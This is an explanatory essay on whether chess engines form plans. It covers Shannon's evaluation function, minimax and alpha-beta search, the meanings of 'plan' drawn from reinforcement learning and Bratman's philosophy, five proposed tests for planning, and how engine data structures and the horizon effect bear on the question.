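# Whether chess engines form plans, and what planning means for a game-playing program

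## How a chess program chooses a move

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, and today's engines are far stronger than any human player. Whether they plan is a separate question from how well they play, and people who agree on every detail of how an engine works still disagree about the answer.

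Suppose an engine has White in a level middlegame and moves a rook from a1 to d1, onto a file with no pawns in the way. The move captures nothing and threatens nothing. A commentator explains that White has begun a plan to bring the other rook to the d-file and then break in among Black's pawns with one of them. The programmer says the program only tried out the legal moves, gave each a score, and played the one with the highest. The first chess algorithms did not earn the commentator's kind of praise. *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess*, an essay on the field's history, cites a 1953 paper by Alan Turing that called the best of them "aimless".

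### Plies, trees and scores

The programmer's account goes back to Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Shannon wrote the paper eight years before the first full working chess program appeared, and the encyclopedia article *Computer Chess and Search* credits it as the basis of most early programs.

A ply is one move by one side. Two plies, one by White and one by Black, make a full move in chess. Shannon counted in full moves, so "three moves deep" in his 1950 paper means six plies. The game tree has the current position at its root, a branch for each legal move, then a branch for each legal reply, and so on.

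To compare the positions in the tree, a program needs numbers. Players have long counted material in pawns: a queen is worth about 9, a rook 5, a bishop or a knight 3. Shannon put these values into an evaluation function, a procedure that scores a position without looking any further ahead:

score = material − 0.5 × weak pawns + 0.1 × mobility + …

Each term is White's total minus Black's, so a positive score favours White. Material is the sum of the piece values, with the king set at 200 so that its loss outweighs everything else. A weak pawn is doubled (two on one file), backward (lagging behind its neighbours) or isolated (no friendly pawn on an adjacent file). Mobility is the number of legal moves. Shannon offered the weights 0.5 and 0.1 as rough guesses and the whole formula as an illustration.

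Engines still report scores in pawns, though the unit no longer corresponds directly to material. In Stockfish, the leading engine of recent years, a score of one pawn now means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent.

A chess program uses minimax to turn scores into a choice, valuing a position on the assumption that each side picks the move best for itself. White picks the highest score available and Black the lowest. If White in the rook example has only two moves to consider, and Black has only two replies to each, the tree is two plies deep and has four end positions.

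| End position | White's move | Black's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rook takes a defended pawn | A quiet move elsewhere | +1.0 |
| 2 | Rook takes a defended pawn | Black recaptures the rook | −4.0 |
| 3 | Rook to d1 | A pawn move | +0.4 |
| 4 | Rook to d1 | Black puts a rook on the d-file too | +0.2 |

Material is level at the start. In position 1, White is a pawn up, which scores 1. In position 2, White has won a pawn and lost a rook, which scores 1 − 5 = −4. For simplicity, mobility is equal in both positions. In positions 3 and 4, neither side has captured anything, but White has four and two more legal moves than Black, respectively. Each extra move is worth a tenth of a pawn, so the scores are 0.4 and 0.2.

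The calculation runs backwards from the ends. If White takes the pawn, Black has a choice between +1.0 and −4.0 and picks the second, so the capture is worth −4.0. If the rook goes to d1, Black picks +0.2 over +0.4. White then compares the two results:

max( min(+1.0, −4.0), min(+0.4, +0.2) ) = max(−4.0, +0.2) = +0.2

The program plays the rook to d1. The highest number in the table, +1.0, does not affect the choice, because Black will not allow that outcome. The line that both sides follow under the rule is called the principal variation. Here it is rook to d1, then Black's rook to the same file.

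A program that stopped after one ply would have taken the pawn, because White is a pawn ahead right after the capture. Shannon warned that this kind of evaluation makes sense only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, one side is temporarily a queen ahead, so the score is meaningless. A program therefore has to follow captures until the position is quiet before evaluating it.

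Nothing in those four rows corresponds to a second rook on the d-file or a break-in among Black's pawns, so the programmer's view seems stronger so far. But a seven-ply search is long enough to include lines in which White achieves both. If one of those lines holds up against Black's best replies, the score that led the program to choose the rook move comes from that line. "It only maximised a score" is true of both the two-ply and seven-ply searches, and it doesn't explain what went into the score.

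### Why every engine stops and guesses

Chess has no dice or hidden cards, and its drawing rules bring every game to an end. Shannon noted, using the game theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, that every position is therefore a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw with best play. A program that searched every line to the end of the game could play perfectly without piece values, by scoring the final positions +1, 0 or −1 and applying minimax.

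Shannon's estimate shows why no program calculates every variation to the end of the game. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a full move, one by each side, gives roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 full moves, which gives 1,000^40, or 10^120, variations from the starting position. Shannon wrote that a machine calculating one variation per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, but the same figures give about 10^106 years. A machine a billion times faster would still need some 10^97 years. Storing the right move for every position in advance would not help either, since Shannon put the number of possible positions at roughly 10^43.

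For some games a formula makes search unnecessary. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. For example, the player to move loses with piles of 1, 2 and 3, because 01, 10 and 11 have two ones in each column. A machine can win from any winning position by applying this test to the result of each available move and picking one that leaves the opponent in a losing position. Westinghouse built such a machine and showed it at the New York World's Fair. It played perfectly by testing positions only one ply ahead, so strong play doesn't necessarily show that a program plans.

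Nobody has found a formula that gives the true result of any chess position, and Shannon doubted that anyone would. Every engine therefore stops searching before the end of the game and estimates the result. Searching six plies (three moves by each side) produces about 10^9 positions, and at a microsecond each they would have taken Shannon's imagined machine more than 16 minutes a move. Shannon called a search of every line to a fixed depth type A. He expected better play from a type B program, which would follow forcing moves further and ignore pointless ones. Modern engines also skip much of the tree, and they can still make errors because they miss something just beyond the point where they stop, which programmers call the horizon effect.

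Human players also stop searching early. Shannon quoted the American master Reuben Fine, who called the idea that masters foresee nearly everything "pure fantasy" and recommended noting the main consequences for two moves, while working out forced lines as they come. Shannon also reported an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had masters analyse positions aloud. In one case, the master examined 16 variations, up to nine plies long, and considered 44 positions in all. If a short search ruled out planning, this master could not have been planning either. Any difference in planning between the master and an engine must therefore come from something other than search length, perhaps from how the master picked those 44 positions.

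### Tactics and strategy

Chess players divide the game into tactics and strategy. Tactics are short sequences of forcing moves, such as checks, captures and direct threats, that win material or give mate. In a fork, for example, one piece attacks two others at once. Strategy concerns lasting advantages, such as a sound pawn formation, a safe king or a rook on an open file. A tactical idea works or fails within a few plies, and a player can check it by calculating. Players can seldom check strategic ideas this way, and they talk of plans mostly when discussing strategy.

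Shannon's design handles strategic and tactical considerations in different parts of the program. The evaluation function scores "long term" features, whose effects last beyond the variations the program can calculate. An appendix lists these features, including a rook on an open file. Shannon left forks and discovered checks off the list because examining specific variations handles them better. He added that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of consideration. The distinction depends partly on search depth. An advantage that takes twelve plies to have an effect is strategic for a six-ply program, which can account for it only through a term in the evaluation function, while a program that searches twenty plies can find the resulting gain directly.

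A program can therefore choose the same rook move for two different reasons. A shallow program plays it because the formula rewards open files or mobility, without calculating what the rook will do there. A deep program may play it because it searched to the seventh ply and found the break-in. The commentator, who sees only the board, cannot tell which reason led to the move. Shannon also pointed out that a programmer can change a machine's style by changing a few coefficients. Giving positional weaknesses higher values produces a positional player, and searching forcing lines more intensively produces a combination player.

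### The two families of engine

Stockfish, an open-source engine that volunteers maintain, follows Shannon's approach. It uses alpha-beta search, which gets the minimax result while skipping branches that cannot change it, and scores positions where the search stops. Version 16.1 removed the last of the hand-written evaluation formula, and a small neural network, trained on very large numbers of positions, now supplies the score. The current release, version 19, came out in September 2026 and gained up to 44 Elo points on version 18 in the developers' own tests. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate players in competitive chess, a lead of 100 points predicts about 64% of the points in a match.

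Leela Chess Zero (Leela), the best-known engine of the other family, is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela's neural network is much larger than Stockfish's and has two outputs: a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. Both guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which visits promising moves more often. The latest stable release, 0.32.1, dates from November 2025, though Leela enters tournaments with newer development versions. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that Leela played more than 100 Elo points stronger with a network built on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, than with its earlier type of network.

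Stockfish currently leads. In the 2026 season of the main contest, the Top Chess Engine Championship, it won the 100-game final 59–41 against Reckless, a newcomer that also uses alpha-beta search. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* counts this as its twelfth victory in a row. Leela, the usual runner-up, missed the final after scoring 31 points in qualifying, behind Stockfish on 35 and Reckless on 34, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. Stockfish's lead over Leela is not enormous. In the final of the championship's knockout cup in November 2026, Stockfish beat Leela by five wins to four, with fifteen draws, and Monroe and colleagues list three events from 2023 and 2024 that Leela won ahead of Stockfish.

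These results are little help in deciding which method is closer to planning, partly because the two families of engine are no longer fully separate. For version 19, Stockfish's developers used a Leela network to rescore all the training positions, hundreds of billions of them. Stockfish's evaluation is therefore partly derived from Leela, the engine it beats.

### The question and the evidence

The commentator and the programmer may disagree about whether an engine of either family forms plans partly because they use the word "plan" differently. It can mean a line of moves worked out in advance, or an aim that guides the choice of moves over a longer stretch of the game, and an engine might have one without the other.

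The remaining questions depend on evidence from several sources. The algorithms show what a program computes before each move and what, if anything, it keeps for the next. Some researchers have written programs with explicit plans, which provide a standard of comparison. A large network is harder to interpret than a search procedure, but experiments on its internal activity can test whether it represents future moves. Other sources are the games played by engines and people, and philosophers' arguments about when it is right to attribute a plan to a machine.

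Shannon observed that the machine in his 1950 paper would always make the same move in the same position unless its designer added an element of chance. Such a machine could put a rook on d1, bring up the other rook and break in on the seventh rank, in the order a commentator had predicted, even though it started its calculation afresh at every move.

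## What "plan" and "planning" can mean

In March 2020 Thorsten Czub, posting as mclane in the thread *When will the chess programmers write an engine that plans* (2020) on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, asked for an engine that would create a plan and develop a main line leading to something. Czub complained that the usual engines only play within the horizon of their search. Daniel Shawul (2020), an engine programmer, answered that all engines plan unless they play on static evaluation alone, which scores a position without looking ahead.

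Czub used "plan" to mean a concept: "Where to manoeuvre the pieces and WHY to do so." In Czub's view, a search might test the concept, but the line of moves that an alpha-beta engine reports was not a plan. Shawul used "planning" to mean the look-ahead search itself, and "plan" to mean the sequence of moves the search tries to find. Neither disputed how engines work. Shawul wrote that the problem was the definitions, and Czub replied that the two of them agreed.

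Programmers, philosophers and chess writers use "plan" in at least four senses, and an engine can plan in one sense without planning in the others.

### Choosing moves with a model

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Their chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* defines planning as any computation that takes a model of the environment and produces or improves a policy. A model is anything that lets an agent predict how the environment will respond to its actions, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The rules of chess give the exact position after each of White's moves, but not Black's reply. Minimax predicts that reply by assuming Black will choose the best move available.

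An experiment in the chapter shows how little this kind of planning requires. A program has to find its way through a maze of 47 squares and gets a reward of 1 on reaching the goal. It keeps a table with a value for every move from every square, all zero at first, and a record of where each move has led. Between real moves it carries out a number of planning steps. In each step it picks at random a square it has visited and a move it has tried there, looks up the outcome, and adjusts the table:

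new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward + 0.95 × best value at the next square − old value)

The first such update raises the value of the move into the goal from 0 to 0.1. Updating a move that leads to the square beside the goal then raises that move's value from 0 to 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0095, and over many updates the values spread back towards the start. Without planning steps, the program needed about 25 runs through the maze to get close to the best route. With five planning steps per real move it needed about five runs, and with fifty it needed three. Each planning step updated the value of a single move. This is planning by Sutton and Barto's definition, even though the program never drew up a route or set an intermediate goal.

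Every engine that searches also meets the definition. So does the Nim machine at the World's Fair, because Sutton and Barto count comparing positions one step ahead as planning, though as an almost degenerate case. Shawul's exception for static evaluation would exclude the Nim machine.

The two definitions also differ on Leela. Shawul's earlier post cites Leela, with its search limited to one playout, as an example of strong play without planning, because the network's immediate output decides the move. Sutton and Barto, however, distinguish planning at decision time from planning in the background, which improves a policy long before the agent needs it. Leela's network learned from games in which the program searched, so planning in their sense helped shape the move even if none took place during the game.

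Psychologists usually use a narrower definition. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) define planning as mentally simulating the consequences of possible actions and choosing the action with the highest expected value. This definition is close to look-ahead and still doesn't require any aim beyond the value of the outcome.

### Lines and trees of moves

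"Plan" can also mean the product of planning. *Planning to Plan*, a section of Steven LaValle's textbook on planning algorithms, describes problems such as building a stack of blocks, where a solution is a suitable sequence of actions. A sequence is enough because no opponent moves the blocks. In chess the opponent chooses every second move, so a line of four White moves and the three Black replies between them works as written only if Black plays all three.

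A plan that covers every reply has to be a tree. With Shannon's figure of 30 legal moves, White needs one move now, an answer to each of 30 replies, an answer to each of 900 continuations after that, and then 27,000 more:

1 + 30 + 900 + 27,000 = 27,931 decisions

That is the size of a complete conditional plan for just four White moves. The principal variation is only one path through such a tree, and a different reply from Black leads to another branch.

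Shawul defines a plan as a sequence of moves that will reach the winning position. Most searches stop long before either side has won, so if the definition is taken literally, an engine seldom has a plan even though it is always planning.

Another poster in the thread, Ovyron, asked Czub to imagine a person who spends ten years on one move and arrives at the same line an engine found in a minute. If the person has a plan, why doesn't the engine? This is a good reply to anyone who thinks speed or depth disqualifies a machine, and Czub had said that a plan doesn't need a search depth of 30 or 40. It is a weaker reply to the claim that a line of moves isn't a plan, because the person might not have a plan either.

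### Aims that settle later moves

Max Euwe, who took the world championship from Alexander Alekhine in 1935, once said that Alekhine could see five or six times as much, "but I have a plan". Winter, in *Chess Planning*, found the remark in a 1982 magazine article. The remark makes sense only if a plan is something other than a line of moves, because otherwise Alekhine would have had the longer plans. A player on the chess site Lichess describes the same distinction. The player already had a plan and only had to work out how to carry it out, including whether to exchange a pawn before advancing another.

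The philosopher Michael Bratman made plans of this kind the basis of a theory of intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) then turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. The paper starts from the fact that thinking takes time and no agent can weigh every option at every moment. Someone who decides to buy a book this afternoon has only a partial plan. They can decide later which route to take to the shop and how to pay.

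A plan also affects what its owner thinks about. Someone who plans to buy a book at a shop has to work out how to get there, and rules out options that conflict with the plan. A partial plan leaves more options available than a detailed one. Spending all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay for the book in cash, but not with a plan that doesn't specify how to pay.

Plans also have to be stable, since a person who reconsidered at every street corner would save no effort by having decided. But they must be revocable, because people make them without knowing everything that will happen. Bratman and colleagues give their agent a filter that discards options incompatible with its existing plans, and an override that brings some of these back for consideration when a serious problem or opportunity comes up. The filter saves the agent from weighing every option, but it will sometimes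 discard a better one.

In Bratman's sense, a plan is something an agent has adopted. An agent can know which actions tend to produce which results without having decided to take any of them. Chess students learn that rooks belong on open files, for example, but that knowledge alone is not a plan. In the example of the rook on d1, White has a plan only after deciding to play on the d-file and letting that decision narrow the choice of later moves.

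Chess removes part of the motive for such plans. Bratman and colleagues worry that the world will change while the agent is still deliberating, but a chess position doesn't change until somebody moves. Computation is still limited, because the clock is running and nobody can search to the end of the game, but this limits a person much more than a machine that examines millions of positions a second. An engine may be fast enough to do without commitments and start afresh at every move.

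Chess teachers have long recommended committing to a plan. The Soviet grandmaster Alexander Kotov, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, thought that following a second-rate plan consistently was better than having none, and that wandering aimlessly was the worst thing a player could do.

Kotov himself struggled to follow this kind of advice at first. Exeter Chess Club's *Planning* reprints his account of studying a game that the Soviet master Romanovsky said he had won with a single basic plan. Kotov tried to play the same way, but when he prepared a long siege of a pawn on a6, threats would appear on the f-file and the game would break up into separate episodes. He concluded that Romanovsky had faced a much weaker opponent, and that between equals a "single plan" is a series of strategic operations, each with its own idea drawn from the position at the time.

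Others think even this is too demanding. *Unifying Plan or Short-term Plan*, an article for players, says that players in modern games usually plan two or three moves ahead, then wait to see what the opponent has in mind. Winter also quotes the English master William Hartston, who held that bad plans lose as many games as good ones win. If Hartston is right, the result of a game is poor evidence of whether either player had a plan.

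### Plans that an observer attributes

In the TalkChess thread, a poster called carldaman shared a game in which the engine CyberNezh, playing Black, beat the engine Phalanx in 33 moves. CyberNezh moved a rook to h6 via f6, put its queen on h4, pushed its g-pawn to g4 and then sacrificed its other rook on f3, all in front of White's castled king. Carldaman accepted that engines may not plan, but thought that search and good evaluation could produce something that looked a lot like planning. An observer who concluded after move 15 that Black was attacking the king would have been prepared for the queen move and pawn advance that followed.

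Saying that an engine has a plan in this sense means that describing it as having one predicts what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. The observer needs no information about the program. Chessprogramming wiki's *Planning* explains that a bonus for a rook on an open file and another for a rook on the seventh rank are enough to mimic strategic planning.

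A described plan is weak evidence of planning unless it was stated before the moves were played. Siegbert Tarrasch, annotating a win at Leipzig in 1894, claimed to know of no other game with so detailed a plan, one that led almost to mate. His note also includes how the remaining 20 moves turned out, so he must have written it after the game. David Bronstein, one of the strongest players of the 1950s, doubted that anyone carries out a plan from beginning to end against an equal opponent, and observed that the annotator who gives that impression is often the winner. The Spectator Australia's *Best-laid plans* (2021) agrees that many of the grand plans in old game collections could only have been mapped out in hindsight, but adds that modest plans are indispensable.

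Separately chosen moves can look like the execution of one plan when the opponent is too weak to interfere. One of carldaman's critics, jp, pointed out that an engine with ten times its rival's computing power will produce play that looks more "positional". Kotov discovered much the same effect in Romanovsky's game.

Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that nobody can observe human planning directly either. Researchers mostly infer it by fitting a computational model to people's choices and checking how well the model predicts them. No theory yet describes the actual mental process of human planning in chess. Comparing engines with human planners therefore means comparing a process whose code anyone can read with a mental process that psychologists have only partly reconstructed.

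### What Shawul and Czub still disagree about

Shawul is right that engines search ahead, and Czub is right that a search can return a move without any concept of where the pieces should go and why. Neither disputes the other's point. But Czub also argued that engines cannot abstract from a position. In Czub's view, people see structures and paths across the board and can form a plan that contains no legal sequence of moves, whereas an engine has to generate moves.

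This claim is about what happens in people and programs, and it could be false. Ovyron rejected the part about people after watching more than 120 hours of the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura explaining his plans during play and hearing only the ordinary "I go there and they go there". Dann Corbit, another poster, took a middle position. He thought a person may decide on a pawn storm, an advance of several pawns against the enemy king, without calculating how it ends, then work out the rest when the finish is within reach, and that computers do this to some extent too. Robert Hyatt, posting as bob, saw strategy as only a substitute for calculation that a player cannot complete.

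None of them said what observation would change their mind. The four meanings suggest some.

### Five tests

Whether a plan is a line of moves or an aim, it concerns the future, so a player or program that has one must represent positions that have not yet arisen. The representation may be incomplete, as when a person pictures a knight on d5 without picturing the other pieces. This incompleteness makes Czub's plans without legal moves possible.

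A goal-directed plan also needs an aim that is more general than any particular move and compatible with several routes, because Bratman's partial plans leave the means open. The aim has to affect which move the player chooses. Otherwise it could be a story the player tells afterwards, like the ones Bronstein suspected. The aim must last over several moves for the plan to be stable, but the player must be able to revise the plan when it fails, because it rests on incomplete information.

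| Test | Evidence that supports it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Future positions are represented | A log of positions examined, a spoken analysis, or internal activity from which a researcher can read later moves | The choice depends only on features of the present board |
| The aim is more general than a move | The same aim goes with different routes and move orders | The only thing the routes share is a high final score |
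| The aim affects the choice | Changing the aim, or the reason for it, changes the move | The move stays the same whatever happens to the aim |
| The aim lasts over several moves | Something kept from earlier moves explains the present choice better than the position alone | A newcomer who sees only the present position chooses the same way |
| The aim is revised when it fails | An obstacle leads to a new route, and a fatal obstacle to a new aim | The player goes on with moves that no longer serve a purpose |

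In this reference, look-ahead has to pass only the tests of representation and influence on the choice. A goal-directed plan has to pass all five tests. A plan that an observer attributes to a program doesn't have to pass any of them, as long as it predicts the program's moves.

Evidence that a plan lasts over several moves is the easiest to misread. A program that starts afresh at every move may pursue the same target for ten moves because the target remains attractive, so consistent moves don't show that anything carried over. The control is to compare its moves with those of an equally strong player who sees the current position but not the earlier moves. A program with no memory also changes course when the position changes, so a change of course counts as revising a plan only if the program had a lasting aim to revise.

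### A knight on its way to d5

A club player with White has a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4. Black has pawns on d6 and e5 and no c-pawn, so no pawn is in place to drive a piece away from d5. White wants the knight on that square. Getting there takes at least four moves, and White intends to go through e1, c2 and e3.

If the player says "I want it on d5, probably through e3" before touching the knight, that is evidence that the player represents a future position, and it is better evidence than the same sentence said after the game. The first move, a retreat from f3 to e1, is also informative. On an otherwise empty board, a knight attacks eight squares from f3 and only four from e1, so the retreat could lower the evaluation by 0.4 of a pawn under the mobility term in Shannon's formula. A knight on d5 attacks eight squares, the same as on f3, so something about d5 other than mobility must justify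 the journey.

The plan's generality shows when the knight is on c2, halfway to d5. Black's bishop moves to g5, where it could capture a knight on e3, and White no longer has a dark-squared bishop to oppose it. The player takes the knight through b4 instead, still reaching d5 in four moves overall. A memorised list of squares would have given the player no reason to consider b4, but the player was aiming for d5 and needed only another route.

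To find out whether the aim affected the choice, an experimenter can show similar players the original position with one change, a Black pawn on c7 that can later advance to c6 and chase the knight from d5. If they leave the knight on f3 instead of moving it to e1, the security of d5 was part of the reason for the original move. The weakness of this experiment is that it changes the board as well as the aim, and a program that merely searched deeply enough might respond in the same way. With a neural network, a researcher can try to alter the internal representation directly and leave the board unchanged.

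To test duration, the experimenter shows the newcomers the position after the first move, with the knight on e1, and asks what White should play. If most of them put the knight back on f3 while the original player goes on to c2, an earlier decision is probably still guiding the player. If nearly all of them choose c2, the position alone is enough to explain the move, and the player's memory of aiming for d5 may have contributed nothing. A missed opportunity would be stronger evidence. If Black blunders while the knight is travelling and the newcomers see the winning reply at once, but the player continues towards d5, the player has made the kind of mistake that Bratman's filter would produce.

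The bishop on g5 has already forced a change of route. White has to make a larger change to the plan if Black advances the pawn from d6 to d5 while White's knight is still on c2, White takes the pawn, and Black recaptures with a piece. That piece now occupies d5, the square White wanted. White may still move the knight to b4 or e3, since it attacks d5 from either square, but the purpose is now to attack the piece there.

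## What alpha-beta search computes and what it keeps

Alpha-beta search is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and the program looks two plies ahead. Black has two replies to A, worth +0.3 and −0.1, and 30 replies to B. The first reply to B that the program tries is worth −0.5.

| Step | Line examined | Score | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, then Black's first reply | +0.3 | A is worth +0.3 at most |
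| 2 | A, then Black's second reply | −0.1 | A is worth exactly −0.1 |
| 3 | B, then Black's first reply | −0.5 | B is worth −0.5 at most, which is less than A |
| 4 | None of B's other 29 replies | – | White plays A |

The other replies to B cannot raise its score above −0.5. If one of them is worth +9, Black will choose the −0.5 reply instead, and if one is worth −9, B is even worse. The program finds the same move as minimax after scoring 3 positions instead of 32. It does this by keeping track of two numbers as it searches. Alpha is the score White can already be sure of, and beta is the lowest score Black can already limit White to. After step 2, alpha is −0.1, so the program abandons any other White move as soon as it finds a reply that scores −0.1 or less.

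If the program had started with B, it would have saved nothing. With no score from A to compare, it would have had to examine all 30 replies to B and then both replies to A. Good ordering matters more as the search gets deeper. *From MiniMax to Manhattan* (Marsland and Björnsson, 1997) states that, in the best case, alpha-beta visits roughly the square root of the number of positions that minimax visits. With 30 legal moves at every turn, a six-ply minimax search scores 729 million end positions. A perfectly ordered alpha-beta search scores about 54,000. About 27,000 of these show what score White can guarantee, and about as many show that Black can prevent White from getting more.

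### The principal variation as a plan

The principal variation in the example is A followed by the reply worth −0.1. A deeper search gives a longer line that includes White's own later moves. Engines usually display the principal variation while they calculate, and it is the most obvious candidate for a plan.

The search works out much more than this line. To establish what White can guarantee six plies ahead, it needs a complete conditional plan for three White moves, which takes 1 + 30 + 900 = 931 decisions. The engine displays only one line from this plan and plays one move. Parts of the rest may stay in memory as separate table entries until later results overwrite them.

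The displayed line also becomes less reliable towards the end. In a 12-ply search, 12 plies of look-ahead support the first move, but only two support White's last move in the line, at ply 11. Human players are often surer of their goal than of the moves that lead to it. The club player with a knight on f3 was sure about d5 but left open whether to get there through e3 or b4. A principal variation lists every square on the route without marking any of them as the destination.

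### What the refinements store

Real engines add several techniques to alpha-beta search, and any of them might be where an aim is hidden.

An engine cannot easily predict how long a 12-ply search will take, so it uses iterative deepening, searching one ply deep, then two, then three, until time runs out. Each iteration takes so much longer than the one before that the early ones add little to the total time. The engine starts each iteration with the best line from the previous one, which gives that line a kind of persistence, but the line gets no bonus for having been chosen before. If another move scores a hundredth of a pawn higher at 12 plies, the engine switches to it. Unlike Bratman's agents, who save effort by not reconsidering what they have settled, the engine reconsiders its choice at every iteration.

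The transposition table stores results for positions already searched, since different move orders often lead to the same position. *Transposition Tables* (2026), a guide to Stockfish's code, lists the contents of a 10-byte entry: part of a key that identifies the position, a best move, a score from the search, a static evaluation, the depth of the search, and a byte for the entry's age and the kind of score. No field records the purpose of the best move. The kind of score matters because the search skips some moves, which can leave a score as only a bound. In the two-move example, the position after A would have an exact score of −0.1, while the position after B would have only "at most −0.5".

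Engines also store moves that have worked elsewhere in the tree. The killer heuristic stores a few of the best moves found at each depth, and the history heuristic keeps a table of all possible moves and gives a move credit whenever it turns out best somewhere. If a knight move from e3 to d5 keeps proving strong in different lines, its credit rises, and the engine tries it early in new positions. This credit is the closest thing to an aim that an alpha-beta engine stores, because it isn't tied to a particular line. But it only affects which moves the engine examines first, and adds nothing to the score of a position with a knight on d5.

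A modern engine also uses the order of moves to decide how deeply to search each one. Under late move reductions, it searches the first few moves to full depth and the later ones less deeply. If a later move does surprisingly well in the shallow search, the engine searches it again at full depth. This resembles Bratman's filter and override, except that Bratman's agent discards an option because it conflicts with something the agent has decided to do, while the engine searches a move less deeply because similar moves have scored badly. A plan can narrow the search much further. PARADISE, an early program built to make explicit plans, searched far smaller trees.

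The null move is another way to save work. The engine lets one side pass, which the rules of chess forbid, and searches the resulting position less deeply than usual, typically by two plies. This search returns only a score. If the score still favors that side enough to cause a cutoff, the engine assumes a real move would do at least as well and stops searching the branch. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where passing would be better than any legal move, so most programs switch the null move off in the endgame.

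Quiescence search and extensions, by contrast, make some lines longer. Quiescence search follows captures after the last regular ply, for the reason Shannon gave, and some programs also include other dramatic moves, such as promotions. An extension adds a ply when a move is forced, for instance when a king must escape check. An engine can therefore follow a sharp attack well beyond its nominal depth, as a person with a definite idea would, but it searches further because of the kind of move, regardless of any purpose the line may serve.

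### What survives to the next move

After the opponent replies, the engine begins a new search from the new position but keeps information from earlier searches. According to a comment in Stockfish's source code, the program must advance an age counter at the start of every new search. The counter marks earlier entries in the transposition table as old but leaves them available. *CPW-Engine search*, the Chessprogramming wiki's code for a teaching engine, similarly ages the credits in its history table instead of erasing them.

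Suppose an engine searches 12 plies, plays its move, and gets the reply it expected. It has already searched the new position 10 plies deep, so it can look up much of that work and reach new depths sooner. After an unexpected reply, it has less work to reuse, because the earlier search may have cut off that branch after finding only a bound on its score.

These leftover entries can change which move the engine chooses. They save time, which lets the engine search deeper, and some hold scores from deeper searches than the new one has reached. Two copies of an engine, one with its old table and one with an empty table, may therefore choose different moves in the same position with the same time on the clock. But the old table contains only analysis that the second copy could redo with more time.

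A program can carry information from one game to the next without storing a plan. Marsland and Björnsson describe BEBE, a program that kept positions from its previous games in a permanent transposition table so that it would not repeat its mistakes.

### The horizon effect

Because the engine keeps no aim, it can make the same kind of mistake several times in a row. Suppose White's bishop is trapped, and Black will win it on ply 4 after any quiet move. White can delay the loss until ply 6 by advancing a pawn that Black has to capture.

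| White's first move | Material after 4 plies | Material after 6 plies |
|---|---|---|
| A quiet move | −3 | −3 |
| The pawn sacrifice | −1 | −4 |

A four-ply search scores the sacrifice at −1 and the quiet move at −3, so the engine gives up the pawn. The sacrifice's true score is −4. Quiescence search misses Black's capture on ply 6 because it is White's turn after ply 4, and the usual procedure lets the side to move decline all captures and accept the current score. At the next move the pawn is already gone, and the engine may delay the loss again if White has something else to give away.

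The name "horizon effect" comes from Hans Berliner's *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), which traces the errors to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rule for stopping the search. His thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), gives an example with a three-ply search, and *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) retells the example in modern notation.

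White's bishop on a4 is under attack from a pawn on b5. If it retreats to b3, another pawn advances to c4 and traps it. The program's search finds this within three plies, and it also finds a higher-scoring move, the pawn advance e4–e5, which attacks a knight on f6. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight. If Black takes the pawn instead, White retreats the bishop to b3 and the regular search ends. The quiescence search considers only captures, and the pawn move to c4 isn't one, so the program scores the position as if White had saved the bishop by giving up a pawn.

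One move later the threat is still there. The program now gives up a rook for the bishop on d7, because after Black recaptures, the retreat to b3 again comes on the last ply. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a position in which they were well ahead into a hopeless one.

Friedel describes the program as developing a foolish plan to save the bishop. This description predicts the program's moves well, since an observer who accepted it would expect one useless sacrifice after another. But a person trying to save the bishop would notice after the first sacrifice that the idea had failed, and would have a reason to distrust the second. The program has no record of an attempted rescue. It compares the scores available in the new position, and a sacrifice comes out ahead again.

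Richard Greenblatt, who wrote the strongest chess program of the late 1960s, found a partial remedy. Whenever his program found a new best move, it searched that move's principal variation another two plies to check that the advantage was still there. This exposes the trick with the bishop, but not a threat that takes two moves to carry out. In 1992 Tony Marsland, quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki, still called the effect an unresolved defect of chess programs. Deeper search has made the crude cases rare by moving the horizon further away, though people have found ways to exploit what lies beyond it.

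### When a bonus looks like a strategy

A program that moves a rook to an open file and later to the seventh rank appears to be carrying out a plan. Suppose its evaluation function adds 0.3 of a pawn for a rook on an open file and 0.4 for a rook on the seventh rank. Playing White, the program moves its rook from a1 to d1 and gains the 0.3. Several moves later a Black piece stops guarding d7, and the program moves the rook there and gains the 0.4. A commentator says the rook went to d1 in order to reach d7.

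A programmer can test this explanation by deleting the bonus for the seventh rank. The program will still move the rook to d1, because the open file is worth 0.3 on its own, but it will then have no particular reason to continue to the seventh rank. If White had played the first move only for the sake of the second, both should have disappeared. The commentator has treated two separate preferences as a means and an end. The test is harder to apply to current versions of Stockfish, whose neural network produces one score and has no separate term for rooks to delete.

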